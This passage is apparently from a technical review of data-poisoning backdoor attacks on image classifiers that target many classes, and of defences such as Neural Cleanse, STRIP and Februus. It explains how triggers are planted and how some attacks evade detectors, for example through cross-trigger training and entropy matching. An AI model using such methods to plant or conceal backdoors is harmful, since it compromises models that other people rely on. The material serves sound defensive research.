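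To measure how much poisoning some classes helps attacks on others, Schneider and colleagues poisoned exactly one image in each of 100 classes and varied the number of poisoned images in the other 900. As that number grew, the success rate on the 100 classes rose from almost nothing to more than 70%, but with random grids it did not rise. A company that carefully checks every training photograph of its managers, but not those of other staff, could therefore still end up with a backdoor that lets someone pass as a manager if a single poisoned photograph slips through.

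The attack becomes less reliable as the number of classes grows. Schneider and colleagues used 12,000 poisoned images on three larger collections:

| Classes | Poisoned images per class | Shared codes | Random grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6 | 99.73% | 99.98% |
| 4,000 | 3 | 91.75% | 0.03% |
| 6,000 | 2 | 47.31% | 0.02% |

Schneider and colleagues describe the attack as controlling models with up to 6,000 classes, but at that size it succeeds only 47% of the time. That is still far above chance, and the poisoned images made up only 0.15% of the data. They cite earlier work showing that attackers could tamper with a larger share of some web-scale datasets, for instance by taking over domains that host the images.

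The experiments suggest that the attack doesn't need precise knowledge of the victim's model, although *SFIBA* states that it does. For the larger collections, CLIP, a general model trained on pictures and captions, stood in for the victim, a ResNet. The visibility of the triggers is a more serious drawback. When Schneider and colleagues blended the code faintly into the whole image instead of stamping it in a corner, the success rate was only 0.4% with 2,000 poisoned images and reached 92.9% with 8,000.

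### Less visible triggers for every class

In March 2026, Lin, Chen and colleagues reported in *IU* a success rate of up to 91.3% on the same 1,000 classes, using faint noise and a poisoning rate of 0.16%, or about two images per class. Schneider and colleagues' blended codes had failed at that rate.

Lin and colleagues use the same kind of binary codes, with 50 bits, but don't draw them on the image. They treat each class as a point in a graph and connect two classes if their codes differ in fewer than five bits. A graph convolutional network, which passes information along these connections, then produces one noise pattern for each class. Connected classes tend to get patterns that push the classifier in similar directions. Training penalises patterns that lower the image's signal-to-noise ratio below 30 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about eight grey levels per pixel.

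Each class has one pattern for all images, so the triggers are fixed. They are also adversarial, because the attacker trains them to make a clean ResNet-18 output the target class before any poisoning. The main victim model is another ResNet-18, so some of the 91.3% may come from images that the noise would have pushed to the target class even without a backdoor.

*SFIBA* assigns each target class a hidden trigger in one colour channel of a small image block, so the triggers differ in position. With 3% of the data poisoned, the average success rate across all classes was 99.72% on CIFAR-10 and 99.75% on GTSRB. With 2.5% poisoned, it was 99.24% on 100 ImageNet classes.

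The number of blocks that fit in an image caps the number of classes this method can target. Each 8 × 8 block needs an equally wide gap around it so that shifts and rotations in training do not make blocks overlap. A 32 × 32 pixel CIFAR-10 image therefore has room for four blocks, or 12 targets with three channels. The larger ImageNet pictures have room for 300. Targeting all 1,000 classes would require smaller blocks or gaps, whereas shared codes only need more bits.

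### All classes with correct labels

All these attacks give poisoned images false labels. Yin and colleagues instead built a clean-label attack on all classes at once. Repeating earlier clean-label attacks for several targets did not work. When they ran COMBAT with a different random seed for each target, the average success rate was 15.3%, compared with 11.13% for Narcissus, a similar attack.

The generator adds the noise pattern for the class "ship" to training photographs of ships, which keep their correct label. After training, the attacker adds ship noise to a photograph of a cat so that the model classifies it as a ship. As in any clean-label attack, the noise must be a stronger signal than the ship itself. The noise patterns must also be similar within each class and different between classes.

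Yin and colleagues train such a generator in two ways, both using a clean surrogate model. In the faster method, they overlay each ship photograph with fine detail from another picture, which lowers the surrogate's confidence that the photograph shows a ship. The generator then learns to produce noise that restores this confidence and brings the photograph's internal activations close to the average for ships. Noise that can overcome the overlaid detail is also stronger than the natural features that the detail obscured.

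The other version first trains the generator on pictures from every class except ships, to produce noise that makes the stand-in network classify them as ships. It then trains the generator on real ships. Using all the other classes provides far more training pictures, and the resulting noise works on a wider range of networks. This is the version that partly fooled networks without a backdoor in the control described above.

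Against ResNet and VGG victims, both versions succeeded on more than 99% of images from CIFAR-10, 90 animal classes and 100 ImageNet classes. This required poisoning 0.4% of the training images, which for CIFAR-10 is 200 images, or 20 per class. Clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The versions differ more when the victim's architecture is unlike the stand-in's. With a ResNet as the stand-in and a vision transformer as the victim, the quicker version succeeded on 74.14% of CIFAR-10 images and the slower one on 99.88%.

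*MTAttack* (2025) plants several triggers, each with a freely chosen target, in vision-language models, which describe pictures in words. Unlike classifiers, these models have no fixed list of classes, so each target is a concept that the attacker wants the description to mention.

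## Defences that reconstruct the trigger

Someone who downloads a trained model usually has its weights and some correctly labelled images, but not the training data, and doesn't know what a trigger might look like. To look for one, the defender can use trigger inversion, which searches by optimisation for a small pattern that makes the model assign clean images to a given class. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang et al., 2019) introduced the approach, and most later inversion methods change one part of it.

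A reconstructed pattern is evidence of a backdoor only if it is small, because a large enough patch can make any classifier output any class. To make a clean traffic-sign classifier label every sign "stop", a patch has to cover or outweigh the features of 42 other classes. If an attacker has planted a 4 × 4 pixel trigger for "stop", a patch of that size is enough on any sign. The smallest patch for an infected class is therefore no larger than the attacker's trigger, which is usually small so that people don't notice it.

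### The smallest patch for each class

The search uses the patch formula, T(x) = x(1 − m) + pm, but here the mask m and the pattern p are unknown. For each class t, the program adjusts both to minimise

L(F(x(1 − m) + pm), t) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images x. The first term is small if the network assigns the patched images to class t. In the second term, |m| is the sum of all mask values, which for a solid patch is simply the number of pixels it replaces.

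The weight λ sets how strongly the search penalizes large masks. If λ is too low, the search produces a large patch, and if it is too high, the mask shrinks until the patch no longer moves images into class t. The program therefore adjusts λ during the search to keep more than 99% of the images in class t. Mask values can be anything between 0 and 1, so the program can improve the mask in small steps instead of switching whole pixels on and off.

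The search can succeed without finding the attacker's exact pattern. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on the results of a US government research programme, the output of an attacked model often changes slowly around inputs that carry the trigger. This makes the trigger easier to find by following the gradient of the loss.

However, the formula uses the same mask and pattern for every image. A BadNets trigger fits this assumption, but a trigger computed for each input may not.

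### The anomaly index

The search produces one mask per class, and the defender then has to decide whether any of them is suspiciously small. Wang and colleagues compare each mask with the median size s̃. They also calculate the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the distances between the individual sizes and s̃. For a mask of size s,

anomaly index = |s − s̃| / (1.4826 · MAD)

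If the sizes follow a normal distribution, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives an estimate of the standard deviation. A mask with an index above 2 then has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. Only unusually small masks count as evidence of a backdoor.

In one hypothetical ten-class model, a single class is infected, and the masks have sizes 16, 52, 58, 61, 64, 66, 69, 72, 75 and 80. In another, five classes are infected, and the sizes are 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 64, 66, 69, 72 and 75.

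| | One infected class | Five infected classes |
|---|---|---|
| Median size | 65 | 41 |
| MAD | 7 | 25.5 |
| 1.4826 · MAD | 10.4 | 37.8 |
| Smallest mask's distance from the median | 49 | 27 |
| Anomaly index of the smallest mask | 4.7 | 0.7 |

When one class is infected, most mask sizes are within ten pixels of the median, so the mask of size 16 stands out. When five are infected, the median falls between the small masks and the large ones, and all ten sizes are about equally far from it. The infected classes then no longer stand out from the median, although anyone reading the list would notice the two groups.

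### Results against fixed triggers

Wang and colleagues tested six attacked models. Four had BadNets triggers, white squares in the bottom right corner, and the other two were face recognition models from Liu and colleagues' Trojaning attack. The anomaly index was above 3 for all six attacked models and below 2 for all their clean counterparts. The method also flagged 23 uninfected classes in a model with 1,283 classes and one in a model with 2,622.

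The recovered patches made the models output the target class on more than 97.5% of images, but they were not always the attacker's patches:

| Model | Size of the attacker's trigger | Size of the recovered mask |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.8 |
| PubFig faces | 576 | 171.1 |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 3,598 | 574.2 |

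In the BadNets models, the recovered patch appeared in the same corner as the original. In the two Trojaning models, it appeared elsewhere in the picture, looked different and was much smaller. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Trojaning attack retunes particular neurons in a way that also affects others, making the model respond to a wider range of patterns.

The defender can also use a recovered patch to repair the model. The defender stamps it on a fifth of the images in a small clean training sample, keeps their correct labels, and trains the model on the sample once. This unlearning reduced the success rate of the attacker's original trigger to 6.7% or less in all six models. Training on clean images alone left the success rate above 93% in the BadNets models.

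Removing neurons that react to the recovered patch was less reliable. In the Trojan Square model, removing 30% of the neurons in one layer reduced the recovered patch's success rate to 10.1%. The attacker's trigger still succeeded on 87.3% of images because it activates largely different neurons.

The search takes longer when there are more classes. For the model with 1,283 classes, it took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total. Stopping the search early, then completing it only for the most suspicious classes and a random sample of the others, reduced the total to 1.3 hours. For the larger face models, a full search could take up to 17 days.

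### Larger triggers and more infected classes

Wang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method. Filling the square with random colours did not affect detection, but enlarging it did, because a large trigger is no longer small compared with the masks of uninfected classes. On GTSRB, detection failed once the square was larger than 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture. On YouTube Face, which has 1,283 classes, uninfected classes need larger masks, so detection still worked for triggers covering 39% of the picture.

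They then infected several classes at once, each with its own trigger:

| Dataset | Classes | Infected classes up to which detection worked |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 3 (30%) |
| GTSRB | 43 | 8 (18.6%) |
| PubFig | 65 | 24 (36.9%) |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 375 (29.2%) |

All these limits are below half, the point at which the index must fail. They are presumably lower because real mask sizes vary more than those in the invented example. An attacker can easily exceed these limits. Wang and colleagues found that the MNIST, GTSRB and PubFig models could hold a separate trigger for every class with no effect on accuracy.

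Even then, only the outlier test failed. The search still recovered a patch resembling the original for every infected class. When all 43 GTSRB classes were infected, unlearning all 43 recovered patches reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83%. A cautious defender could therefore skip the outlier test and unlearn the recovered patch for every class.

When one class has several triggers, a single search finds only one of them. In the GTSRB model with nine triggers, each a white square at a different position, it took three rounds of searching and patching to bring every trigger's success rate below 5%.

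If a backdoor is source-specific, for example turning only images of a 3 into an 8, no small patch turns all digits into an 8. The defender therefore has to search each pair of source and target classes separately, using only images from the source class. Ten classes require 90 searches instead of ten. Wang and colleagues found a backdoor for one such pair on MNIST. The same search should help against an all-to-all attack with a fixed patch, since only ten of the 90 pairs would be infected.

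### When no small pattern works on every image

The Input-Aware attack causes a deeper failure because the search itself no longer finds the backdoor. Nguyen and Tran ran *Neural Cleanse* on CIFAR-10 models trained with and without the attack's cross-trigger mode, which teaches the network to ignore triggers made for other images. The model trained without this mode had an anomaly index of 9.43, far above the threshold of 2, while the model trained with it passed the test.

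Varying the trigger from image to image therefore did not by itself hide the attack, because one small pattern could still activate the backdoor in all the images. Nguyen and Tran explain that with cross-trigger training, no such pattern exists. The full attack also evaded detection on MNIST and GTSRB, as did its all-to-all version.

Patching every class worked on GTSRB because the search had found the triggers and only the outlier test had failed. If the search instead returns patterns unrelated to the attacker's triggers, unlearning those patterns may not remove the backdoor.

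*Marksman Backdoor* reports that its models also passed *Neural Cleanse* on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and TinyImageNet. Three features of the attack could explain this. Every class is a target, so the anomaly index could fail even if the search found a small pattern for each class. The triggers depend on the image, so such patterns may not exist. The noise also covers the whole image, so it gets a high penalty in a search that adds up mask values. On a CIFAR-10 image, a mask value of 0.05 at each of the 1,024 pixels adds up to about 51, compared with 16 for a solid 4 × 4 patch.

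The anomaly index alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart, but the mask sizes would help. If all the masks were unusually small, patching every class might still work, but if they were as large as in a clean model, the defender would need a different way to search for the trigger.

### Judging each class on its own

Infected classes can hide one another only if the defender compares classes. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) avoid this comparison in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*. They mainly consider classifiers with only two classes, such as healthy and ill patients, where two masks are too few to define an outlier.

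For each image, these defences search for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify it, then try that change on other images from the same class. A change barely large enough for one image usually fails on another if the network is clean. But the attacker's pattern is among the smallest changes that work for many images in an attacked network, so a change found for one tends to work on the rest.

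They measure this with the expected transferability, the probability that the change found for one random image also works on another. For any pair of images, there are three possibilities: both changes work on the other image, neither does, or only one does. If the first two have probabilities P_both and P_neither, then

expected transferability = P_both + ½(1 − P_both − P_neither) = ½ + ½(P_both − P_neither)

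The ½ in the middle is there because, when only one change transfers, it is equally likely to come from either image. If P_both is 5% and P_neither is 75%, the result is 15%. If P_both is 80% and P_neither is 10%, it is 85%. A value above ½ means that both changes transfer more often than neither does, which Xiang and colleagues take as the sign of a backdoor.

This threshold doesn't depend on the number of classes, the type of data or the size of the image. Xiang and colleagues report that it worked on six image datasets, and that the method extends to models with many classes and several attacks. The method assumes that in a clean model, more than half of all image pairs share no small change, which has been observed in classifiers but not proved. It also assumes that in an attacked model, a single pattern works on most images.

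Harikumar and colleagues apply a similar idea to their Multi-Target Trojan Attack, which plants a different patch for each target class. Their defence works in three steps:

1. Take one clean image and one possible target class, and search for a patch that sends this image to that class. The patch may cover at most a quarter of the image's width and height, or 8 × 8 pixels on CIFAR-10.
2. Paste the patch on other clean images and record the predicted classes.
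3. Calculate the entropy of these predictions, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share that falls into class i. A low entropy means that most images went to the same class.

The defender sets the threshold based on the success rate they expect of the attacker. If a trigger sends 90% of images to one of ten classes and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, the entropy is about 0.79 bits. Any patch with lower entropy counts as a trigger. A patch with no effect gives about 3.3 bits if the ten classes are equally common in the test images.

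This method separated attacked models from clean ones perfectly on all four datasets, but the test included only one clean and two attacked models per dataset. *Neural Cleanse* missed all the attacked models and flagged the clean ones as attacked, which conflicts with its good results on clean models in its own evaluation.

Identifying the infected classes was harder. Harikumar and colleagues use the F1 score, which is 1 only if a detector finds every infected class and flags no others. The score was 1.0 on CIFAR-10, about 0.8 on GTSRB and less than 0.5 on YouTube Face. Many classes in the last two datasets resemble each other, and a trigger for one face or sign also leads to similar faces or signs.

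The limit on the patch size is essential. Removing it on CIFAR-10 reduced the F1 score from 1.0 to 0. The search must also cover the trigger's location. A test on a BadNets model assumed that the defender knew this location. For defenders who don't, the proposed solution is to repeat the search at nine positions.

Both methods handle many infected classes, but they look for triggers that work on more than one image, a property that cross-trigger training removes. Even if a defender exactly recovered the Input-Aware trigger for a single photograph, these tests could misclassify it as an ordinary adversarial perturbation. Harikumar and colleagues did not test their detector on such triggers.

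### Searching among the network's activations

An input-specific trigger can look different in every image, but the network still has to turn all these patterns into the same decision. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces FeatureRE, a method that looks for the backdoor in the latent representation, the vector of activations that an inner layer computes for an input.

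They attacked CIFAR-10 models in six ways, including WaNet and the Input-Aware attack, and examined the 3% of neurons most important for the backdoor. Most triggered images produced similar activation levels in these neurons, whatever the images showed. A shortened example with invented numbers illustrates the pattern:

```
clean cat          0.3   0.4   1.2   0.9   0.5
triggered cat      0.2   7.9   1.1   6.1   0.4
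triggered ship     1.5   8.1   0.3   5.9   2.0
```

The second and fourth activations are close to 8 and 6 in both triggered images, while the others depend on the content. FeatureRE searches for such a fixed pattern. It splits the network into a part F₁, which computes the latent representation a = F₁(x), and a part F₂, which turns it into a prediction. For a suspected target class c, it minimises

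L(F₂(a(1 − m) + pm), c)

This applies the patch formula to activations instead of pixels. Because an arbitrary set of activations may not correspond to any real picture, a second network G learns at the same time to alter clean images so that they produce the pattern p. The search has three constraints: G(x) must stay close to x, the selected activations must be nearly the same for all altered images, and the mask may select only a few neurons.

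Because G takes the image as input, it can produce a different trigger for each image, which *Neural Cleanse* cannot do. FeatureRE flags a class if the recovered pattern succeeds on more than 80% of images, so it doesn't compare classes either. It also searches pairs of source and target classes, which suits backdoors whose target depends on the true class.

FeatureRE's average detection accuracy was 93% on four datasets. The tests included the Input-Aware attack, WaNet, ISSBA and a label-specific attack, but no attack that lets the attacker choose any target for any image. FeatureRE removes a backdoor by reversing the sign of the selected activations. With ten clean images per class, this lowered the average attack success rate to 0.26% and hardly affected clean accuracy.

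Instead of assuming a fixed patch, FeatureRE assumes that a small group of neurons responds to the trigger in the same way for every image. It also assumes that triggered images stay close to the originals. A strong change of style, such as Cheng and colleagues' sunset look, could exceed a strict limit on the distance between the two.

*UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) extended inversion to triggers that are simple only when the image is represented in some form other than pixels. For example, a pattern hidden in an image's frequencies may change every pixel but only a few frequency values. UNICORN learns a transformation of the image together with a mask and pattern for the transformed version. It also uses the network's activations to keep the backdoor's effect separate from the image's normal content.

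The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* gives an average success rate of 95.60% for the triggers UNICORN recovered in tests with eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The search therefore found patterns that work, but this rate doesn't measure how often UNICORN would correctly tell an attacked model from a clean one. That also depends on how well such patterns work on clean models.

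### Separating normal features from backdoor features

BTI-DBF, a method from 2024, starts with the normal features instead of the trigger. *BAN* (2024) describes its first step as a search for a mask m over the latent representation a that minimises

L(F₂(am), y) − L(F₂(a(1 − m)), y)

where y is the true class. The features that the mask keeps should be enough to classify the image correctly, and the remaining ones should lead to a wrong answer. In a second step, the method searches for a change to the image that leaves the normal features alone and alters the others as much as possible. The formula contains no target class, so having many infected classes should not in itself prevent the search.

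The first step can fail because nothing in the formula limits the mask, and *BAN* found that the mask tends to fill with ones. The method then treats every feature as normal and leaves none to search for the backdoor. *BAN* replaces this step with its own feature separation and reports that this solves the problem.

The Input-Aware attack is fairly conspicuous inside the network. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) similarly separated the features of several attacked models. In the Input-Aware and WaNet models, the features classed as backdoor features caused far more errors than the normal ones. The difference was smaller for other attacks, including the clean-label attack Narcissus. In the same study, defences also countered attacks with prominent backdoor features more easily.

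Some fixed triggers, however, defeat BTI-DBF. *REFINE* (2025) found that it recovered a BadNets patch but not the faint whole-image pattern of a blended attack, one of the oldest types of trigger, and so cleaned the blended images poorly. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports a similar failure with a regular pattern spread over the whole image. The defender had 5% of the clean data, but the images that BTI-DBF generated fell almost evenly into all the classes, so the recovered pattern did not reveal the target class. *Checkerboard* suggests that a dense pattern may be hard to separate from the image's content because the two overlap everywhere.

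A trigger that defeats a search for small patches may therefore be easy to find among the activations, and the reverse can also happen.

### Moving images away from their own class

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Isolate Trigger*, argue that older methods often reconstruct something other than the trigger. For example, if the defender searches for a pattern that makes a face recognition model output a certain actor, the search tends to produce the actor's face. Their method avoids this by changing each clean image to lower the network's confidence in the true class, without aiming for any other class. It then records which class the network assigns to the changed image. If unusually many images from one class end up in the same other class, that pair of classes is suspicious.

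This first stage needs no separate search for each target class, so it is fast. On PubFig, it took 0.53 seconds per image, compared with about 250 seconds for *Neural Cleanse*. A second, slower stage reconstructs the trigger for the suspicious pairs. The defender trains a small clean model F_s for comparison, changes the image at one location i at a time to get xᵢ, and calculates

‖F(x) − F(xᵢ)‖ − ‖F_s(x) − F_s(xᵢ)‖

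If this value is large, the location matters more to the suspect model than to the clean one. Sun and colleagues search for the trigger only in locations whose values fall in a middle range. They reason that a network needs many passes through the data to learn normal features but only a few to learn a trigger, so it should react most strongly to normal features, less to the trigger, and least to noise. This order is the method's main new assumption, and an attacker who trains the backdoor from the beginning might be able to change that order.

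The share of infected classes that each method found was:

| Attack | *Neural Cleanse* | Isolate Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, BadNets patch | 99% | 99% |
| MNIST, two triggers with different targets | 89% | 99% |
| MNIST, stripes over the whole image | 11% | 99% |
| GTSRB, BadNets patch | 70% | 98% |
| GTSRB, stripes over the whole image | 10% | 83% |
| PubFig, a smile as the trigger | 72% | 99% |

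Accuracy alone would hide some of these differences. *Neural Cleanse* had 95% accuracy on GTSRB with stripes because nearly all the classes were clean and it flagged few of them.

Isolate Trigger found 86.5% of the infected classes in an MNIST model with four backdoors, and repair reduced the attack success rate to less than 0.1%. In a PubFig model with four different types of trigger, including a smile and whole-image stripes, it found 89.4% of the infected classes, and repair reduced the success rates from at least 95% to less than 3%.

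These are good results for several coexisting targets, but Sun and colleagues tested neither the Input-Aware attack nor Marksman. The "SSBA" on their list is a source-specific attack, not ISSBA, whose triggers vary with the image. The first stage changes each image separately, so it may not need a reusable trigger. With Marksman, however, an attacker can send images from any class to any other, so images moved away from their own class might not gather in any one place. Such gaps in testing are common, as Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) found in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences. Most of the papers used simple, visible patches, and almost none tested an attacker who knew the defence.

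### Planted triggers and natural ones

Sun and colleagues also ran their method on clean models. It found natural triggers, patterns that nobody had planted, which sent 81% of MNIST images, 74% of GTSRB images and 90% of PubFig images to a single class. Unlearning reduced all three rates to less than 0.3%. A user who only wants a safe model can therefore treat natural and planted triggers the same way, but someone who suspects a supplier of fraud has to tell them apart.

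*EX-RAY* (2021) addresses this problem with symmetric feature differencing. Suppose an inversion method has found a pattern that makes the network classify images of horses as deer. *EX-RAY* takes an ordinary image of each animal and looks for a small set of internal features that, when swapped between the two images, make the network classify the horse as a deer and the deer as a horse. The network normally uses these features to tell the two classes apart. The recovered pattern is probably natural if it changes largely the same features, such as those that respond to antlers, and probably planted if it changes others.

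This test comes after inversion, so it cannot help if inversion finds no trigger. It also assumes that planted triggers use different features from those that normally separate the classes. Hou and colleagues' M-to-N attack may violate this assumption, because it hides faint pictures of real ships in other images to make the network output "ship".

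## Defences that test each input at run time

Trigger inversion has to find a trigger that the defender has never seen. Once the model is in use, however, an attacker must submit an image containing the trigger to use the backdoor, so the defender can test that image. The defender usually does this by sending altered copies of the image to the model and comparing the predictions. Many of these tests need only the model's outputs, so customers who rent access to a model and never see its weights can also use them.

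### Blending the image with others

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, proposed the test that most later work uses as its baseline. The defender blends the incoming image with N clean images, one at a time, and sends the N blends to the model. For each blend n, the model returns a probability pₙᵢ for every class i. The defender then computes the average entropy of these predictions:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ pₙᵢ log₂ pₙᵢ

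With ten classes, the entropy runs from zero for a fully confident prediction to 3.32 bits. Take a photograph of a cat and a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor whose target is "airplane". With invented probabilities and three blends, the test might give:

```
                     plane  auto  bird  cat   deer  dog   frog  horse ship  truck   entropy
patched cat + ship   0.98   0     0     0.02  0     0     0     0     0     0       0.14
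patched cat + dog    0.99   0     0     0.01  0     0     0     0     0     0       0.08
patched cat + truck  1.00   0     0     0     0     0     0     0     0     0       0.00

clean cat + ship     0      0     0     0.50  0     0     0     0     0.50  0       1.00
clean cat + dog      0      0     0     0.50  0.25  0.25  0     0     0     0       1.50
clean cat + truck    0      0     0     0.25  0     0     0     0     0     0.75    0.81
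```

In the last row, the entropy is 0.25 · 2 + 0.75 · 0.415 = 0.81. The average entropy is 0.07 bits for the patched cat and 1.10 for the clean cat. Blending makes the cat hard to recognise, but the patch is still visible enough to activate the backdoor, so the model still gives one class a high probability.

The formula measures how unsure the model is about each blend. It does not measure whether the predictions differ between blends, although Gao and colleagues explain their test that way. A model that confidently called one blend a ship and the next a truck would get an entropy of zero.

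To set the threshold, the defender runs STRIP on clean images and decides what percentage of them it may wrongly reject. In one CIFAR-10 model, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97 bits and a standard deviation of 0.30. Rejecting 1% of them puts the threshold at about 0.28 bits, and STRIP flags any image with lower entropy.

At that setting, with N = 100, STRIP detected all 2,000 triggered images in each test on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. On MNIST, it detected every image with a large heart-shaped trigger but missed 1.85% of those with a small white square. Ten blends were enough on GTSRB, where they added about 6 milliseconds to a 4.6-millisecond prediction.

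STRIP also handled two cases that are hard for *Neural Cleanse*. It detected a faint Hello Kitty picture laid over the whole image, because the trigger's size doesn't matter if the trigger survives blending. It also detected ten triggers for ten different classes, because it never compares one class with another. With the threshold set to reject 0.5% of clean images, it missed at most 0.1% of triggered images for any target.

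The blending test did not work on a source-specific backdoor, which needs an object from the source class as well as the trigger. Blending weakens that object, so the model becomes less sure of its prediction. Gao and colleagues found that triggered and clean images still had different entropy distributions, but concluded that a defender without any triggered samples could not use the difference.

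An attacker can also train the network to evade the test. Gao and colleagues added randomly labelled blends of triggered images to the training data. The backdoor still worked 99.95% of the time, and triggered images now had about the same entropy as clean ones. However, the entropy of clean images rose above 3 bits, which would make a defender suspicious. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a retraining method that matches the two entropy distributions directly, so that no threshold separates them.

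### STRIP against triggers that depend on the image

Cross-trigger training lets the Input-Aware attack defeat STRIP, although the attack was not designed to do so. If the defender blends a triggered image of a cat with an image of a ship, the trigger no longer matches the picture, and the model's prediction is as uncertain as it would be for any other blend. Nguyen and Tran found that the entropies of triggered images covered a similar range to those of a clean model, for both the single-target and all-to-all versions of the attack.

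They published only plots, but Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) measured the effect using AUROC in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*. AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen triggered image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. STRIP scored 0.283 against the Input-Aware attack on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet.

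A score that far below 0.5 means triggered images usually had higher entropy than clean ones. A defender who flagged high entropy instead of low would have scored 0.717 on this attack but missed ordinary patch triggers.

The result also depends on the network. On 200 ImageNet classes, STRIP scored 0.421 against the same attack on a convolutional network and 0.944 on a Swin transformer. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the architecture. One possible reason is that the transformer learned to react to triggers even when they don't match the image. Its cross-trigger accuracy would show whether this happened.

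*Marksman Backdoor* also reports similar entropy distributions for clean and triggered images on its own models. The number of target classes can't fully explain this, since STRIP caught ten fixed triggers with ten targets. STRIP's blending weakens Marksman's faint noise and changes the image the generator computed it for. Marksman has no cross-trigger training, so the weakening of the noise may matter more than its mismatch with the blended image.

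### Finding the region behind a prediction

Another group of defences looks for the part of the image that caused the prediction. They use Grad-CAM, a method for explaining the output of a convolutional network. In the last convolutional layer, each filter k produces a small map aₖ that records how strongly it responds at each position. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score s of the predicted class would rise if those responses grew, and averages this over all positions to get a weight αₖ:

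αₖ = average of ∂s/∂aₖ over all positions

heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖ aₖ)

Suppose two filters have weights of 2 and −1. In a corner where they respond with 5 and 1, the heatmap value is 2 · 5 − 1 · 1 = 9. In the middle of the picture, where they respond with 1 and 4, the sum is −2, which is set to 0. The heatmap therefore highlights the corner as the reason for the prediction.

SentiNet, an early defence of this kind, cuts out the highlighted region and pastes it onto other images to see whether it changes their labels too. This works only if the trigger is reusable. Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019), in *Februus*, skip that step and repair every incoming image, whether or not it looks suspicious:

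1. Compute the heatmap and scale it to run from 0 to 1.
2. Cover the region above a threshold with a neutral colour. The threshold was 0.7 for CIFAR-10, chosen so that repair would cost less than two percentage points of accuracy.
3. Fill the hole with a generative network that has learned to complete pictures from clean, unlabelled images with random gaps.
4. Classify the repaired picture.

Leaving the hole empty instead of filling it lowered accuracy by as much as 10%. On CIFAR-10, with an 8 × 8 pixel flower as the trigger, Februus reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0.25%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 90.79% to 90.18%. On two traffic-sign datasets and one face dataset, the success rate fell from 100% to at most 0.12%.

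The heatmap shows which parts of the input led to the model's prediction, whatever the class, so the defence doesn't depend on how many targets the attacker has. With different triggers for different faces, the attack's success rate after repair was 0.04%. A source-specific backdoor was harder to remove, but its success rate fell from 97.95% to 15.24%. Doan and colleagues also trained a network to keep the trigger out of its heatmaps. Strong penalties hid the trigger, but they lowered both accuracy and the attack's success rate and made the network noticeably less confident.

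Large triggers reduce accuracy because Februus has to repaint more of the picture. When a trigger covered a quarter of a traffic sign, Februus still cut the attack's success rate to 1.93%, but accuracy fell to 80.61%.

Removing the trigger region is difficult when the evidence for a prediction is spread over the whole image. Nguyen and Tran ran Grad-CAM on several backdoored traffic-sign models. The heatmap highlighted the trigger for BadNets and two later attacks, but spread across the picture for the Input-Aware attack. They explain that the network has to compare the trigger with the image content, which makes both equally important to the prediction. Cutting out a small region would leave much of the evidence in place, and cutting out a large one would also destroy the object. Triggers that warp the image, change its style or add faint noise to every pixel should cause the same difficulty,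 since there is no separate region to remove.

Nguyen and Tran tested the heatmaps but not the full Februus repair. Repainting part of the image might also break the match between the trigger and the image, so the attack could weaken even if most of the trigger remained.

### Smoothing the image

A simpler approach is to process every image in a way that might destroy the trigger. Nguyen and Tran tried spatial smoothing, which recalculates each pixel from a small neighbourhood, and reducing the number of colour levels. The table gives their results for the Input-Aware attack on CIFAR-10. The last column is the single-target success rate multiplied by the clean accuracy of the all-to-all model.

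| Processing | Clean accuracy, single target | Success, single target | Clean accuracy, all-to-all | Success, all-to-all | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.65% | 99.32% | 94.49% | 93.16% | 93.8% |
| Smoothing, 3 pixels | 69.30% | 99.61% | 68.37% | 66.63% | 68.1% |
| Smoothing, 5 pixels | 35.24% | 99.67% | 34.76% | 35.29% | 34.6% |
| Colour depth of 3 bits | 85.81% | 98.76% | 86.56% | 85.38% | 85.5% |
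| Colour depth of 1 bit | 22.87% | 89.94% | 28.22% | 25.18% | 25.4% |

The product suggests that the all-to-all backdoor is no more fragile than the single-target one, although it looks more fragile. If the all-to-all network still detects the trigger as often as the single-target network does, and fails only when it misreads the true class, its success rate should be close to the product, and the two are within 1.5 points of each other in every row. Smoothing therefore left both backdoors intact and reduced the all-to-all attack's success only as much as it reduced accuracy on clean inputs.

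Smoothing also keeps the trigger matched to its image, because a smoothed picture of a cat still shows the same cat. Blending adds another picture, so the trigger no longer fits.

Although smoothing fails as a repair, it could help with detection. In the single-target attack, it changes the model's answer for many clean images but for hardly any triggered ones, so an answer that stays the same through heavy smoothing is suspicious. Under the all-to-all rule, the answer for a triggered image changes about as readily as for a clean one, so a test based on stable answers should work much less well.

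### Checking whether the answer stays the same

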